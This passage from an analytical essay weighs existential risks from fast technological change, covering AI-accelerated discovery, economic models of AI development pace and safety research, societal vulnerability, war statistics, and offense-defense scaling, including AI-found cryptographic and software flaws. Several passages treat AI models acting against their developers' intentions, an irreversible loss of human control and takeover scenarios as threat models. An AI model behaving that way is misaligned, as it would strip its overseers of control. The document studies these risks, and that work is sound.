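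The forecast is weakest on physical experiments, which thinking can't always replace. MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the requirement from about 1,000 times to 10,000 times to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, and the conservative scenario still easily exceeds it. But in a footnote they describe a less favourable model, suggested by Trammell, in which some experiments have to wait for the results of others and progress rises only with the logarithm of research effort. Under this model, multiplying effort by ten million makes progress only about 13 times faster, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find, and they concede that their case is no longer clear. The forecast therefore depends heavily on how much research can run in parallel.

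The dangers they list include engineered pathogens with nearly 100% lethality, and armed drones the size of insects, so small that one for every person on Earth would fit in roughly one large aircraft hangar. They also list machines that build with atomic precision, which Joy expected by about 2020, and the much larger nuclear arsenals that much larger industries could build. Even peaceful technology could do harm on this scale. If fusion power stations released half as much energy as the sunlight falling on the Earth, their waste heat would warm the planet by tens of degrees. Other dangers are political, such as a dictator whose automated army never refuses an order.

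People have already described all of these, but MacAskill and Moorhouse add that their list leaves out technologies nobody has imagined, "which might be most of them". Their argument for taking AI seriously is therefore partly about unknown technologies. If an AI system discovers a cheap way to kill billions and a person uses it, AI and an unforeseen technology are both causes. Ord's one-in-ten estimate leaves this case out because it covers only AI whose aims conflict with ours.

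### Whether speed adds danger

Fitting a century of invention into a decade doesn't necessarily increase the total danger. Ord puts the risk from unforeseen technologies at 1 in 30. If all of that risk comes from the technologies of the next hundred years, the effect of developing them ten times as fast depends on how the danger arises. If it builds up with time spent at each level of technology, the risk falls to about 1 in 300. If it comes from the discoveries themselves, whatever their speed, the risk stays at 1 in 30 but falls within ten years. If the hazard rate rises with the square of the speed, the total hazard is ten times as large and the chance of catastrophe is about 29%, which is higher than the 20% chance Ord gives to losing control once superintelligence exists.

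MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the last case is dangerous because people and institutions don't speed up along with the research. They imagine the history of the past century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that he and the others would have chosen a much riskier course if they had had only 24 hours.

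They expect rapid progress to raise the annual risk for many years, but they don't argue that it would be worse overall. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's models, total risk can be lower even when annual risk is higher, but only if protection speeds up too, and treaties, elections and public trust may not.

Superintelligent AI could help with much of this, and MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some work should wait for it. There is little point in searching for new drugs by hand if AI will soon do it far better. But some dangers would arrive first. A group could use AI of intermediate ability to seize a country, and would then control the more powerful AI that came later. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is easier than a takeover by AI alone, because the AI would have willing human helpers who already hold some power. New institutions can also take years to negotiate, however good the AI's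 advice is. Superintelligent AI might therefore come too late to protect people, or be controlled by those they need protection from.

### Broken codes

Cryptography is a good place to look for early signs of this, because reasoning alone can defeat cryptographic protections. Codes and digital signatures rely on mathematical problems that seem to take too long to solve. People trust these codes and signatures mainly because experts have tried and failed to break them.

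*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published in July 2026 by Anthropic, a leading AI company, reports that researchers used an AI model to find an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. According to The Hacker News (2026), the model did most of the research, while people supplied direction, computing power and extensive checking. The US standards agency NIST had advanced HAWK to the third round of its selection process only two months earlier. HAWK's designers then withdrew it, according to Wetmore's *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (2026).

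In November, Anthropic released results on lattice cryptography, which hides information in high-dimensional grids of points. NIST's main standards for resisting quantum computers use lattices with extra algebraic structure for efficiency, and Anthropic's new quantum algorithm exploits that structure. As the size n of each structured component grows, the number of steps the algorithm needs grows only like n raised to a multiple of log n, so enlarging the components adds much less security than cryptographers had believed.

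A panel of cryptographers found in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack is not currently a practical threat to the standards, because even against the smallest versions it would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. They expect the attack to improve, but don't know whether it will ever become practical. Other results in the same set strengthened the case for lattices without the extra structure. The panel also mentions separate attacks on codes that use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture in pure theory about how long certain logic problems must take to solve.

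A more serious disclosure followed in December, when Anthropic (2026), in a joint statement with OpenAI, announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet today, while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". Like the mousepox virus, this risk was already possible but unnoticed. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that US officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Still, the companies moved up the replacement of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027.

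None of these discoveries comes close to an existential catastrophe, and they don't show how lethal a future surprise might be. They do support the idea that AI can expose a hidden weakness faster than people can repair it. The researchers warned the government before attackers were known to have the same methods, which is how AI would work as a shield on a small scale. A replacement code was ready, but only because cryptographers had spent years preparing for quantum computers, a different danger that they had anticipated. Replacing a code also doesn't protect messages that somebody has already copied. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the US National Security Agency has warned that adversaries are already collecting data to unlock later.

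MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to bring the fastest progress in fields such as mathematics and computing, and slower progress where experiments are slow or expensive. If they are right, AI will probably reveal dangers in software and encryption well before it reveals new physics or new kinds of organism. That is fairly reassuring about extinction, since a weapon that kills everyone probably has to be physical, and someone would have to test it. But many defences are also physical, and testing would delay them too.

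### Danger per month and danger per step

If AI is both the largest danger and a source of others, how fast companies develop it matters a great deal. The economist Li Gan's models of AI pacing cover the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. One of these models produced the plan to learn first and build later. The catastrophe in all of them is an irreversible loss of human control.

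Gan treats the danger from a model already in use as a state risk, because every month brings it new opportunities to act against its developers' intentions. Training a stronger model, whose properties nobody yet knows, is a transition risk that depends on how much capability the developers add. In simplified form, the hazard rate is

h = (a + b·v) · e^(−K)

where a is the danger per month at the current level of capability, b is the danger per unit of capability gained, v is the speed of development and K is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to K halves the hazard.

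Gaining one unit of capability takes 1/v months, so the total hazard along the way is (a/v + b)·e^(−K) if K stays the same. Halving the speed doubles the first term and leaves the second unchanged. In this model, slowing down therefore helps only if people use the extra time to make AI safer, and the split between a and b determines how much safer they have to make it. Suppose the total hazard at full speed is 0.6, which means a 45% chance of catastrophe.

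| Source of the danger | Chance of catastrophe at full speed | At half speed, with no extra safety knowledge | Cut in the hazard needed for half speed to be safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All from time spent | 45% | 70% | More than half |
| Half from each | 45% | 59% | More than a third |
| All from new steps | 45% | 45% | Any cut at all |

The same reasoning applies to a pause. If a company stops building stronger models and uses all its computing power to serve customers, the danger from existing models continues and the pause only postpones the danger from the next step. If the company uses the pause for safety research, what it learns protects every later model. Gan's plan works partly because computing power doubles every six months in the scenario. After waiting a year, a company needs only an eighth of its computing power to follow its original path, instead of half, and can put much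 of the rest into safety.

Nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. Gan calculates the minimum needed to keep the hazard below a ceiling of about 1% a month without delaying any advance by more than a year. Without protection, the final model's hazard is about 57 times the ceiling, so safety knowledge has to halve it nearly six times. This takes about 17 months at the assumed productivity if all computing power is devoted to safety. The whole period can last at most 30 months, so the plan is impossible if safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed. Actual plans need safety research to be more productive than this minimum, because the company also needs computing power to build the models.

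As an alternative to slowing down, Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers moving computing power from customers to safety research, which leaves the dates of new models unchanged. If customers give up services worth 11.5% of what they would have received during the period, with most of the loss coming early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. If the starting risk is 25%, the chance falls to 14%. These results come from an assumed scenario, but they show that the speed of AI development and the effort spent on safety can vary separately.

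This second model assumes that the danger ends when the most capable AI is finished, which is the optimistic half of the view that AI outweighs the unknown. It also leaves out dangers from outside the laboratory, which continue during any delay. Ord's estimates for everything except AI, added up and spread evenly over the century, come to about 0.09% a year. If that is right, a year's delay is worthwhile whenever it lowers the chance of losing control of AI by more than about a tenth of a percentage point. People who think AI is by far the largest danger therefore have a strong reason to accept delay, as long as somebody uses the time well. That reason is weaker if existing AI models are already helping people to discover new dangers.

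### When the unknown would still matter

Even if superintelligence would remove every later danger, it might take a long time to arrive. At a constant 1 in 30 per century, unforeseen risks would take about 660 years to add up to Ord's 20% chance of losing control. If their hazard rate doubled every century, they would take less than 300 years. Koehler suggested that over a million years the unforeseen would probably be the most likely cause of catastrophe, and Ord agreed that this could be right. Recent progress makes a delay of centuries look unlikely, but a lasting ban on superintelligence or a war that destroyed the chip industry could cause one.

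The last few years before superintelligence could also be unusually dangerous. Suppose AI makes research ten times as fast for three years before anyone has a system that can prevent its misuse. People would then make thirty years' worth of discoveries with roughly today's institutions to protect them. Even a discovery that could not kill everyone might matter. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of an effective missile defence, which would let a nuclear power strike first without fear of retaliation. Its rivals might attack before the defence was ready, and a war at that point could decide who builds superintelligence and how carefully.

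A commenter on Dickens's essay suggested that Ord's categories might be broad enough to cover most possible risks, even if the AI category includes ways to cause a catastrophe that nobody has thought of. In that case, AI could be the largest danger while most of the risk still came from unidentified mechanisms. Researchers who tested AI systems only for known failures would miss these mechanisms.

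## The view that the danger lies in society rather than in inventions

Some scholars, mainly from law, disaster research and international relations, would look first at the society that has to live with an invention, which may cope with it well or badly. They think the other views start in the wrong place by treating technology as the source of the danger, even when those views also expect it to bring protection.

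### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

To people who study disasters, an earthquake is not a disaster in itself. It becomes one when it strikes a place where people live in buildings that can't withstand it. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, apply this idea to existential risk with the formula

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The hazard is the external source of danger. Vulnerability means the weaknesses in society that make people more likely to succumb to the hazard, and exposure is the extent of contact between the hazard and those weaknesses. Liu and colleagues give these quantities no units, so nobody can calculate a risk from the formula, but it implies that halving any of them halves the risk.

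*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) gives an example of how much the surrounding society can matter. Stratospheric aerosol injection would cool the Earth by spraying fine particles high into the atmosphere, where they reflect sunlight. It doesn't appear to threaten a global catastrophe directly. But the particles fall out within a year or two, so somebody has to keep replacing them. If a nuclear war, a solar flare or a volcanic eruption stopped the spraying for a long time, the warming it had been masking would arrive very quickly.

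Suppose two societies use the same invention, aircraft that mask warming. The cautious one masks half a degree and has three fleets, each able to do the whole job. The more reckless one masks four degrees with a single fleet. If a large solar flare has a 10% chance of disabling any given fleet for years, independently of the others, it has a 0.1% chance of removing the cautious society's half a degree of cooling and a 10% chance of removing the reckless society's four degrees.

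Governments keep some vulnerabilities on purpose. Liu and colleagues point to the American policy of being ready to launch nuclear missiles on warning of an attack, even though the warning systems can be wrong. The same warheads would carry less risk of accidental war if the president had to wait for confirmation, but an enemy might then hope to destroy them on the ground. They quote the economist Kenneth Boulding as saying that if nuclear weapons had no chance of going off, they "would not deter anybody".

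Liu and colleagues accept that vulnerability and exposure matter little for the most extreme hazards, such as a physics experiment that made the Earth's surroundings uninhabitable. No way of organising society would help people survive that, but a better organised society might not run the experiment.

The distinction also affects what we can learn from humanity's survival record. In a note to an earlier version of their paper, Cremer and Kemp (2021) point out that the limits on natural risk drawn from this record assume that people were as vulnerable in the Stone Age as they are today. A solar flare that disabled power grids for years could kill a great many people now, but it would hardly have affected hunter-gatherers. The record is therefore poor evidence about how much damage natural events could do to modern civilization. It is better evidence about extinction, because a few groups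 able to live without electricity might be enough for humanity to survive.

### Lists of fatal hazards

Cremer and Kemp also object to how researchers choose which dangers to study. They argue that researchers tend to take a short list of hazards and ask whether each one could kill everyone. This favours speculative dangers, because nobody can yet rule out every way an AI might cause extinction, whereas evidence limits what anyone can plausibly claim about climate change. They write that such a field "will end up writing science fiction". They would rather ask how much an event raises the chance of extinction, given the state of the world, and by what plausible paths. Climate change might then matter mainly because it weakens states that also have to cope with a pandemic or a war.

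That is a better question, but answering it may take as much speculation. A path from crop failures through war to extinction has several steps that nobody has observed. A preference for well-documented dangers would also have misled people in 1935, when Szilard's chain reaction was only an idea.

### Stopping dangerous inventions

Cremer and Kemp ask why researchers so rarely discuss how to stop dangerous technologies if new technologies cause most of the risk. They suspect the reason is technological determinism, the belief that technology follows its own course whatever people decide. Bostrom, for example, has conjectured that unless technological development ceases, people will eventually acquire every important basic capability. In a subtler version, military and economic competition drives countries to build anything that gives them a strong advantage.

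Cremer and Kemp answer with examples from history. Early industrialists adopted coal-fired steam engines when water mills were still more reliable and efficient, because they could put the engines in cities full of people desperate for work. During the Vietnam War, the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon to disrupt enemy supplies, using a weapon close to the one von Neumann had feared. A 1976 treaty then banned the hostile use of such techniques and seems to have curtailed further research.

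The treaty is encouraging, but it was probably an easy case, because states were giving up a weapon that had never given them much advantage. The steam engine shows that social conditions influence which technologies spread, but not that a country can do without a technology its rivals are using to get ahead.

Part of the disagreement is about values. On Bostrom's definition, a civilization that gave up advanced technology forever would have suffered an existential catastrophe, so a permanent halt can't count as safe. Cremer and Kemp reject that definition. Ord adds that people who stopped inventing would eventually fall victim to natural risks. Cremer and Kemp reply that humanity could build defences against asteroids and supervolcanoes without developing every dangerous technology. Natural risk is low enough that there would probably be time to build them. Existing nuclear weapons are a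 stronger objection to a general halt, because they would remain dangerous throughout it.

Cremer and Kemp also doubt that differential technological development is more practical than a ban. Differential development requires people to know years or decades ahead which technologies will be dangerous, and then to slow some and speed up others worldwide. But a ban also requires foresight, because somebody has to decide what to ban.

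In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković hopes to provide that foresight by mapping possible technologies and the links between them, so that people can find the black balls and leave them in the urn. He compares this to the mental map that lets a good mechanic repair a car with tens of thousands of parts. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a mechanic has learned from cars that broke down, and nobody has that kind of experience with technologies that don't exist.

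In the 2021 version, Cremer and Kemp noticed that researchers were often willing to consider halting biological research but not AI. They suggested this might be because AI is central to the future these researchers want. The challenge was fair, but economists such as Gan, Growiec and Prettner have since modelled holding back AI.

### Collapse without a black ball

In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, Manheim adds a fifth kind of vulnerability to Bostrom's four. Even if no single invention would destroy civilization, inventions may accumulate and come to depend on one another so heavily that civilization collapses. He proposes that if technological development continues indefinitely, the possibility of a shock large enough to cause complete collapse "approaches certainty".

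His main example is farming. A farm once needed a family, a blacksmith and draft animals, and a farmer who lost one of these could often borrow from a neighbour. A modern farm may need satellite positioning, specialised computer chips and software that runs on distant servers. If a system needs all N of its parts, and part i fails with probability F_i independently of the others, the chance that the system fails is

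1 − (1 − F_1)(1 − F_2) … (1 − F_N)

If a system has three parts that each have a 1% chance of failing in a year, the chance that at least one fails is about 3%. With a hundred parts, it is 63%. If each of the hundred parts had an equally reliable backup, the chance of some part and its backup both failing would be about 1%, provided the backups don't fail for the same reasons as the originals.

Shared weaknesses are more worrying than separate ones, because independent failures on a few farms don't cause a famine. Carmakers had tried to reduce the risks in their supply chains before the Japanese tsunami of 2011, but then discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from one factory, which the tsunami had shut down. Later research on manufacturing, health care and consumer goods firms found that 12 to 13% of their direct suppliers relied on the same companies further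 up the chain.

Manheim doesn't expect the market to correct this. A company can lose no more than its own existence, so it has little reason to pay for protection against the damage its failure would do to everyone else. Moderate spending on safety could even make the eventual collapse worse. If failures become rare but remain possible, people have longer to build on a hidden weakness. By the time it shows, they may have scrapped the older equipment and forgotten how to use it.

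Manheim says that his hypothesis fails if any of three assumptions is false. He assumes that new technology will keep making at least one critical system, such as agriculture or transport, more efficient but less resilient, that economic growth will not make resources so abundant that resilience becomes easy to afford, and that some weaknesses will remain hard to find in advance. The last assumption may already be weakening, since AI has begun to find flaws in cryptography that experts had missed. Computer networks also survive many failures because engineers designed them to, though Manheim replies that such designs protect only against faults somebody expected.

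These examples fall far short of an existential catastrophe. The carmakers ran short of some paint colours but kept making cars. Liu and colleagues draw on studies of past civilizations, in which quite small shocks could bring down a weakened society, and warn that formerly separate civilizations have now merged into one. A global collapse might therefore leave no unaffected neighbours to help. But to be existential, the collapse would also have to leave survivors permanently unable to recover, and the historical collapses are not evidence that it would.

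If Manheim is right, danger does grow with technology, although no single invention causes it. Much of the danger would also be unforeseen, as the carmakers' dependence on one factory was. But it would come from existing connections that nobody has noticed, so people could look for them now without imagining future science.

### Whose security

Political theorists are more concerned with who defines the danger and who gains power by fighting it. Sears (2020) argues in *Existential security* that governments should treat human-made threats to civilization as a security problem, but with humankind as the thing to protect. He warns that thinking in terms of national security could make these threats worse. In an arms race, for example, each country's attempt to protect itself endangers all of them. Sears wants states and global institutions to rely on mutual restraint and resilience. His position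 parallels Bostrom's as much as it answers it, because Bostrom also blames the world's limited ability to cooperate.

Hobson and Corry (2023), in a response to Sears also titled *Existential security*, doubt that anyone can speak for "humanity" so easily. The word hides large differences in who creates extreme risks and who would suffer from them, and a powerful group could present its own interests as everyone's. They also distinguish threats, which are direct and looming, from risks, which may be only conditions that make some future harm possible. Emergency powers against a threat can end when the threat does, but there will always be more risks, so an emergency declared over risks might never end. They see Bostrom's proposals for worldwide surveillance as the most dramatic sign of where this could lead.

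*In Defense of Posthuman Vulnerability* (Liedo and Rueda, 2021) distinguishes the vulnerability that all humans share from the kind that depends on a person's situation. The paper is mainly about transhumanism, the movement to enhance human beings through technology, and responds to the philosopher Michael Hauskeller, who considers transhumanism incompatible with vulnerability. The distinction is still relevant to Bostrom's hypothesis, because a world can be vulnerable as a whole while some people in it are much more exposed than others. That inequality would persist through most disasters short of extinction.

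There is some evidence that emergency measures can backfire. Cremer and Kemp cite a study of natural disasters which found that more people died where governments used more emergency provisions, even after allowing for the size and severity of the disaster. That is only a correlation, and governments may have been reacting to problems that the study didn't measure. These arguments are also mostly about remedies, so they could all be correct even if many undiscovered technologies would by default destroy the civilization that invented them.

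Ćirković suggests that totalitarianism produces many of the people who would destroy civilization if they could. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. The idea is plausible, but a novel can't show how common such people are. Bostrom's argument that having fewer willing attackers would do little to reduce the risk also applies here.

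### What the two sides still dispute

Bostrom could accept much of this. His hypothesis already makes weak policing and governance part of the cause, and his urn includes ways of organising people, so a badly designed financial system could be a dark ball and a good treaty a white one. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) explains that Ord uses the term "existential risk factors" for conditions that make an existential catastrophe more likely or weaken our response to one. Cremer and Kemp object that Ord still gives priority to direct risks, and that nobody understands society well enough to separate them so neatly from risk factors.

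If technological and social factors multiply, it makes little sense to ask what share of the risk comes from technology. Suppose a new weapon multiplies the risk by ten, and rivalry between states multiplies it by ten again. Removing either one would cut the risk by 90%, so their shares would add up to 180%. A more useful question is which one people could change more easily.

Bostrom sees more promise in stronger governance than in giving up technology in general, which he thinks looks "exceedingly unpromising". Ćirković criticises that judgment. Cremer and Kemp, by contrast, think people can refuse particular technologies, and they fear the powers that Bostrom's kind of governance would need. But a ban on a technology has to bind every country able to develop it, so it requires much of the international cooperation that Bostrom says is missing. If small groups could develop the technology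 too, enforcing the ban would also require the policing that Cremer and Kemp distrust.

It is also unclear whether societies become less vulnerable as they grow richer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect a rich society to buy more safety, while Manheim expects companies to keep buying too little. Both views could be right, but about different dangers. After a pandemic, a government can easily see why it needs a vaccine factory, but it may not learn that an entire industry depends on one supplier until that supplier fails.

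## Does destructive reach outgrow protection?

All five views depend on whether protection keeps pace with destructive power. The largest harm anyone could do, the number of actors able to do it, and the harm that people actually suffer can each change separately, though people often conflate them. For example, a government can double its arsenal without using it, and a cheap weapon can spread to thousands of owners even if it becomes no more powerful.

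### Large arsenals with few owners

At the start of 1945, nobody had a nuclear weapon. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, estimate that the number of warheads peaked at about 70,300 in 1986. In their latest update, they estimate a total of 12,187 at the beginning of 2026, 83% below the peak. The largest possible harm therefore rose enormously for forty years and then stopped rising, although people still knew how to build more bombs. Most of the reduction came in the 1990s, after the Cold War. This counts against any simple law tying arsenal size to the state of technology.

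But the danger has fallen less than the number of warheads. A war can destroy each city only once, so the last 50,000 warheads added much less to the possible harm than the first few thousand. The total is still falling only because the United States and Russia are dismantling warheads they had already retired. The number available for use, now about 9,745, rose in 2025 for the ninth year in a row, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026). SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, expects countries to start adding warheads faster than they dismantle them soon.

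Nuclear weapons have spread slowly. One country had them in 1945, and nine have them today. As far as anyone knows, no private group has ever had one. Bostrom gives treaties and other efforts against proliferation part of the credit for limiting ownership, though he attributes to luck the fact that we have not yet invented a technology that destroys civilization by default. Meanwhile, the bombs became much cheaper. Nielsen notes that the Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars, while one estimate puts a far more powerful later American bomb at $4.9 million in 1996 dollars, including its development. But fissile material is still hard to get, so the lower cost has not led to many more owners.

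Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. If the chance of nuclear war were 0.1% a year, 81 years without one would be 92% likely. At 1% a year it would still be 44% likely, and at 3.7% a year it would be 5% likely. The record is therefore good evidence against a very high annual risk. But someone who thought 0.1% and 1% equally plausible in 1945 should now favour the lower figure by only about two to one. A risk of 1% a year would mean an even chance of nuclear war within the next seventy years.

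### How deadly wars have been

Wars in general provide a longer record. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), by the computer scientist Aaron Clauset, restates his study of 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003. Battle deaths range from 1,000, the minimum for inclusion, to 16.6 million in the Second World War. Above about 7,000 deaths, the sizes fit a power law, which means that each tenfold increase in size makes a war rarer by the same factor, here about 3.4.

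Under such laws, the average of even a long run of observations can mislead. Clauset imagines American heights following one, with the same average as today. About 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone meeting them in random order could see only short people for a very long time, and conclude that everybody was short, before meeting a giant who raised the average.

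Large wars might have been rarer after 1940 only by chance. Clauset counts a war as large if it killed at least 26,625 people in battle, which puts it in the top quarter of wars by battle deaths. Large wars began every 6.2 years on average from 1823 to 1939, but only every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003. To test whether chance could explain the difference, he simulated histories that kept the date on which each war began but gave it a size drawn at random from the whole record, so there was no underlying trend towards peace or violence. Even so, 62% of the simulated histories contained a stretch at least as long and as quiet as the one after 1940. If large wars stay as rare as they were in that period, the difference will not become statistically significant until about 2100. In the same model, a war at least as deadly as the Second World War has a 43% chance of happening in any hundred years.

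The result depends partly on how the question is put. Clauset's 62% is the chance of finding such a quiet stretch anywhere in 180 years, but the years after 1945 are of special interest because nuclear weapons and the United Nations arrived then. Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) count 38 wars between states since 1946 in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*. If each had a one in four chance of being large, the chance of five or fewer large ones would be about 6%. This suggests that large wars became less likely, though it just misses the usual 5% threshold. It also slightly overstates the evidence for a decline, since people chose 1945 as the turning point partly because they knew what came after it.

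Some statisticians who have looked directly for a change in the pattern of war have found one. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, modelled wars of every size instead of concentrating on the largest, and found that the most likely date for a change in battle deaths, apparently for the better, was 1950. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2020) found changes in the nineteenth century, around the two World Wars and at the end of the Cold War. So Clauset's model of an unchanging process is probably too simple. But if the pattern of war has changed several times in two centuries, it can change again, and an improvement around 1950 may not last.

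A longer record doesn't settle the matter. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) covers 565 conflicts from the past 2,000 years, each with more than 3,000 casualties. Those with at least 5 million casualties were 93 years apart on average. If they occur at random, any sixty-year period has a 52% chance of passing without one, so sixty years without one is almost no evidence of a decline.

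Cirillo and Taleb also argue that the historical average is too low, because a record of rare and extreme events usually doesn't yet contain the worst of them. After scaling past conflicts to today's population, they estimate that the true average for those above 145,000 casualties is about 37 million, compared with 18 million in the record. Their calculation caps casualties at the world's population. They point out that a war could reach this limit only with modern technology, since a war in ancient Italy could not have killed anyone in Australia. We can therefore use past wars to estimate roughly how often large wars happen, but not how likely one is to come near a limit that no earlier war could have reached.

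In his book *Only the Dead*, the political scientist Bear Braumoeller tested in several ways whether war was declining. According to the Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019), he found that countries started fewer conflicts after the Cold War, but found no long-term decline in the frequency or deadliness of war. Small wars were also as likely as ever to become very large ones. He calculated that if people fight 50 wars in the next century, there is a 13% chance that at least one will kill more than 1% of the world's population in battle, which works out to about a 0.3% chance per war.

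Clauset and colleagues studied how wars grow, using yearly battle deaths from 1946 to 2008. From one year to the next, fighting most often stayed at the same level, but a tenfold increase was about as likely as a tenfold decrease. A war that begins with 1,000 deaths a year and grows tenfold three times ends up killing a million people a year. A nuclear exchange could escalate that much in an afternoon. Civil wars tended to de-escalate once they became very large. The study found no such tendency in wars between states, although it included only 18 that lasted more than a year.

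A quiet spell can easily mislead. The political scientist Dan Reiter (2020) ended *Only the Dead and the Future of War*, a favourable review of Braumoeller's book, by noting hopefully that there had been no war between states since 2003, with the arguable exception of the conflict between Russia and Ukraine. He added that the statistical significance of this was debatable. Less than two years later, Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

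These scholars disagree about whether war has become less deadly, but none finds that deaths have grown nearly as fast as destructive power. In Cirillo and Taleb's data, the worst conflict relative to world population at the time was the collapse of China into three kingdoms around the third century, which may have killed 19% of humanity. The Second World War killed about 3%. Ancient death tolls are very unreliable, and historians often treat decades of fighting as one conflict, but even allowing for large errors, the data show no sign that deaths in war have kept pace with destructive power.

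### Disasters that nobody aims

Protection has worked against natural disasters. Floods, droughts and storms kill far fewer people in a typical year than they did in the 1920s and 1930s, even though the world's population has roughly quadrupled in a century. In 1970, a cyclone killed at least 300,000 people in what is now Bangladesh. Cyclone Sidr, which had stronger winds, killed about 3,400 people there in 2007, after warnings had sent many others to shelters. Yearly deaths from all natural disasters still vary widely, because a single earthquake or tsunami can kill more than 200,000 people.

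This is good evidence that wealth and knowledge can save lives on a large scale, as Pinker and Deutsch expect. Storms also return often enough for people to learn from them and check whether shelters work. But human attackers, unlike storms, look for gaps in defences and change their plans when those defences improve.

### More spending on both sides

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, show that when attackers and defenders both get better tools, which side gains can change as their capabilities grow. In their model of cyberattacks, a program has a fixed number of flaws, which attackers try to find and exploit and defenders try to find and repair. Suppose there are ten flaws, each unit of effort finds one on average, and the two sides search independently.

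| Effort by each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Chance that the defender missed each one | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 3 | 70% | 2.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 0% | 0 |

If each side makes an effort of x, the attacker ends up with x(10 − x)/10 usable flaws. At first, more effort on both sides helps the attacker, because they mostly find different flaws. Later the defender has found nearly all the flaws, which leaves few to exploit.

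Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions. A wall along half a border is of little use because the enemy can go round it, so extending it along the whole border much more than doubles its value. In 1940, Germany avoided the Maginot Line by invading France through Belgium. France had not extended the line, partly because of the cost. If both countries had spent twice as much, France might have been safer.

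The pattern requires that defenders can hold any point they fully cover and, with enough investment, can cover every point. Attackers must be able to find gaps before every point is covered. The attack must also do some damage if it gets through anywhere, and fail if it is stopped at every point.

Missile defence probably doesn't meet these conditions, because interceptors sometimes miss and can get in each other's way. Suppose each interceptor has an 80% chance of stopping its target and each side fires the same number of missiles. If they fire 10 each, two of the attacker's missiles get through on average, and if they fire 1,000 each, 200 do. To expect fewer than one of 1,000 missiles to get through, the defender would need five interceptors per missile, even if misses were independent. Garfinkel and Dafoe had a warship in mind, but the problem is worse for a city under nuclear attack,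 because one warhead may be enough to destroy it. Safety from today's most destructive weapons therefore depends much more on nobody firing them than on being able to stop them.

New technology can also add to what needs protecting. If the program in the table grew to have 100 flaws, an effort of 10 by each side would no longer make it safe. The attacker would find ten flaws, the defender would have missed nine of them, and the attacker would be better off than at any point in the table. So defenders can fall behind even while they improve, if society comes to depend on new systems faster than anyone can secure them.

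The defender benefits when the two searches tend to find the same flaws. If both sides use the same tool and it always finds the same flaws, the defender can repair everything the attacker will find, at any level of effort.

Even where defence wins in the end, attack has the advantage first, so risk rises before it falls, as in a small-scale version of the time of perils. People can tolerate some bad years of ordinary computer crime on the way to greater safety, but not years of exposure to a weapon that needs to succeed only once.

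### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Cyber security now offers a partial test of the model. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model it considered too dangerous to release widely because of its hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could secure important software first. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* confirmed a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks.

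Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, treats finding software flaws and exploiting them as separate skills. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, which mostly measure how well a model turns a flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released around the same time, was about three months ahead. These results are good evidence of a real jump in attack ability, though the tests use simulated networks and known flaws and don't measure successful crimes.

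The evidence about finding flaws is harder to interpret. Reports of serious flaws from 21 major organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing also provided up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, so people were searching much harder than before. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent as much on running them. The security company AISLE reported that some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview.

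The best comparison comes from curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its maintainers had already checked it with several AI tools, and Mythos Preview found only one more flaw, of low severity, and raised four false alarms. That is roughly what one would expect near the bottom of the table, where defenders have already found almost everything. But curl is only one program, and one of the most carefully checked in the world, so most software is probably much further up the table.

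Project Glasswing gave defenders a head start. In the model, if both sides make an effort of 5, the attacker can use an average of 2.5 of the ten flaws. If defenders have already used the new tool to find eight, an attacker who then finds five can use only one on average. But after a flaw is found, somebody has to write the repair, and millions of people may have to install it. Epoch AI concludes that if abilities like these became widely available, people would have to repair flaws much faster to prevent a large rise in successful attacks.

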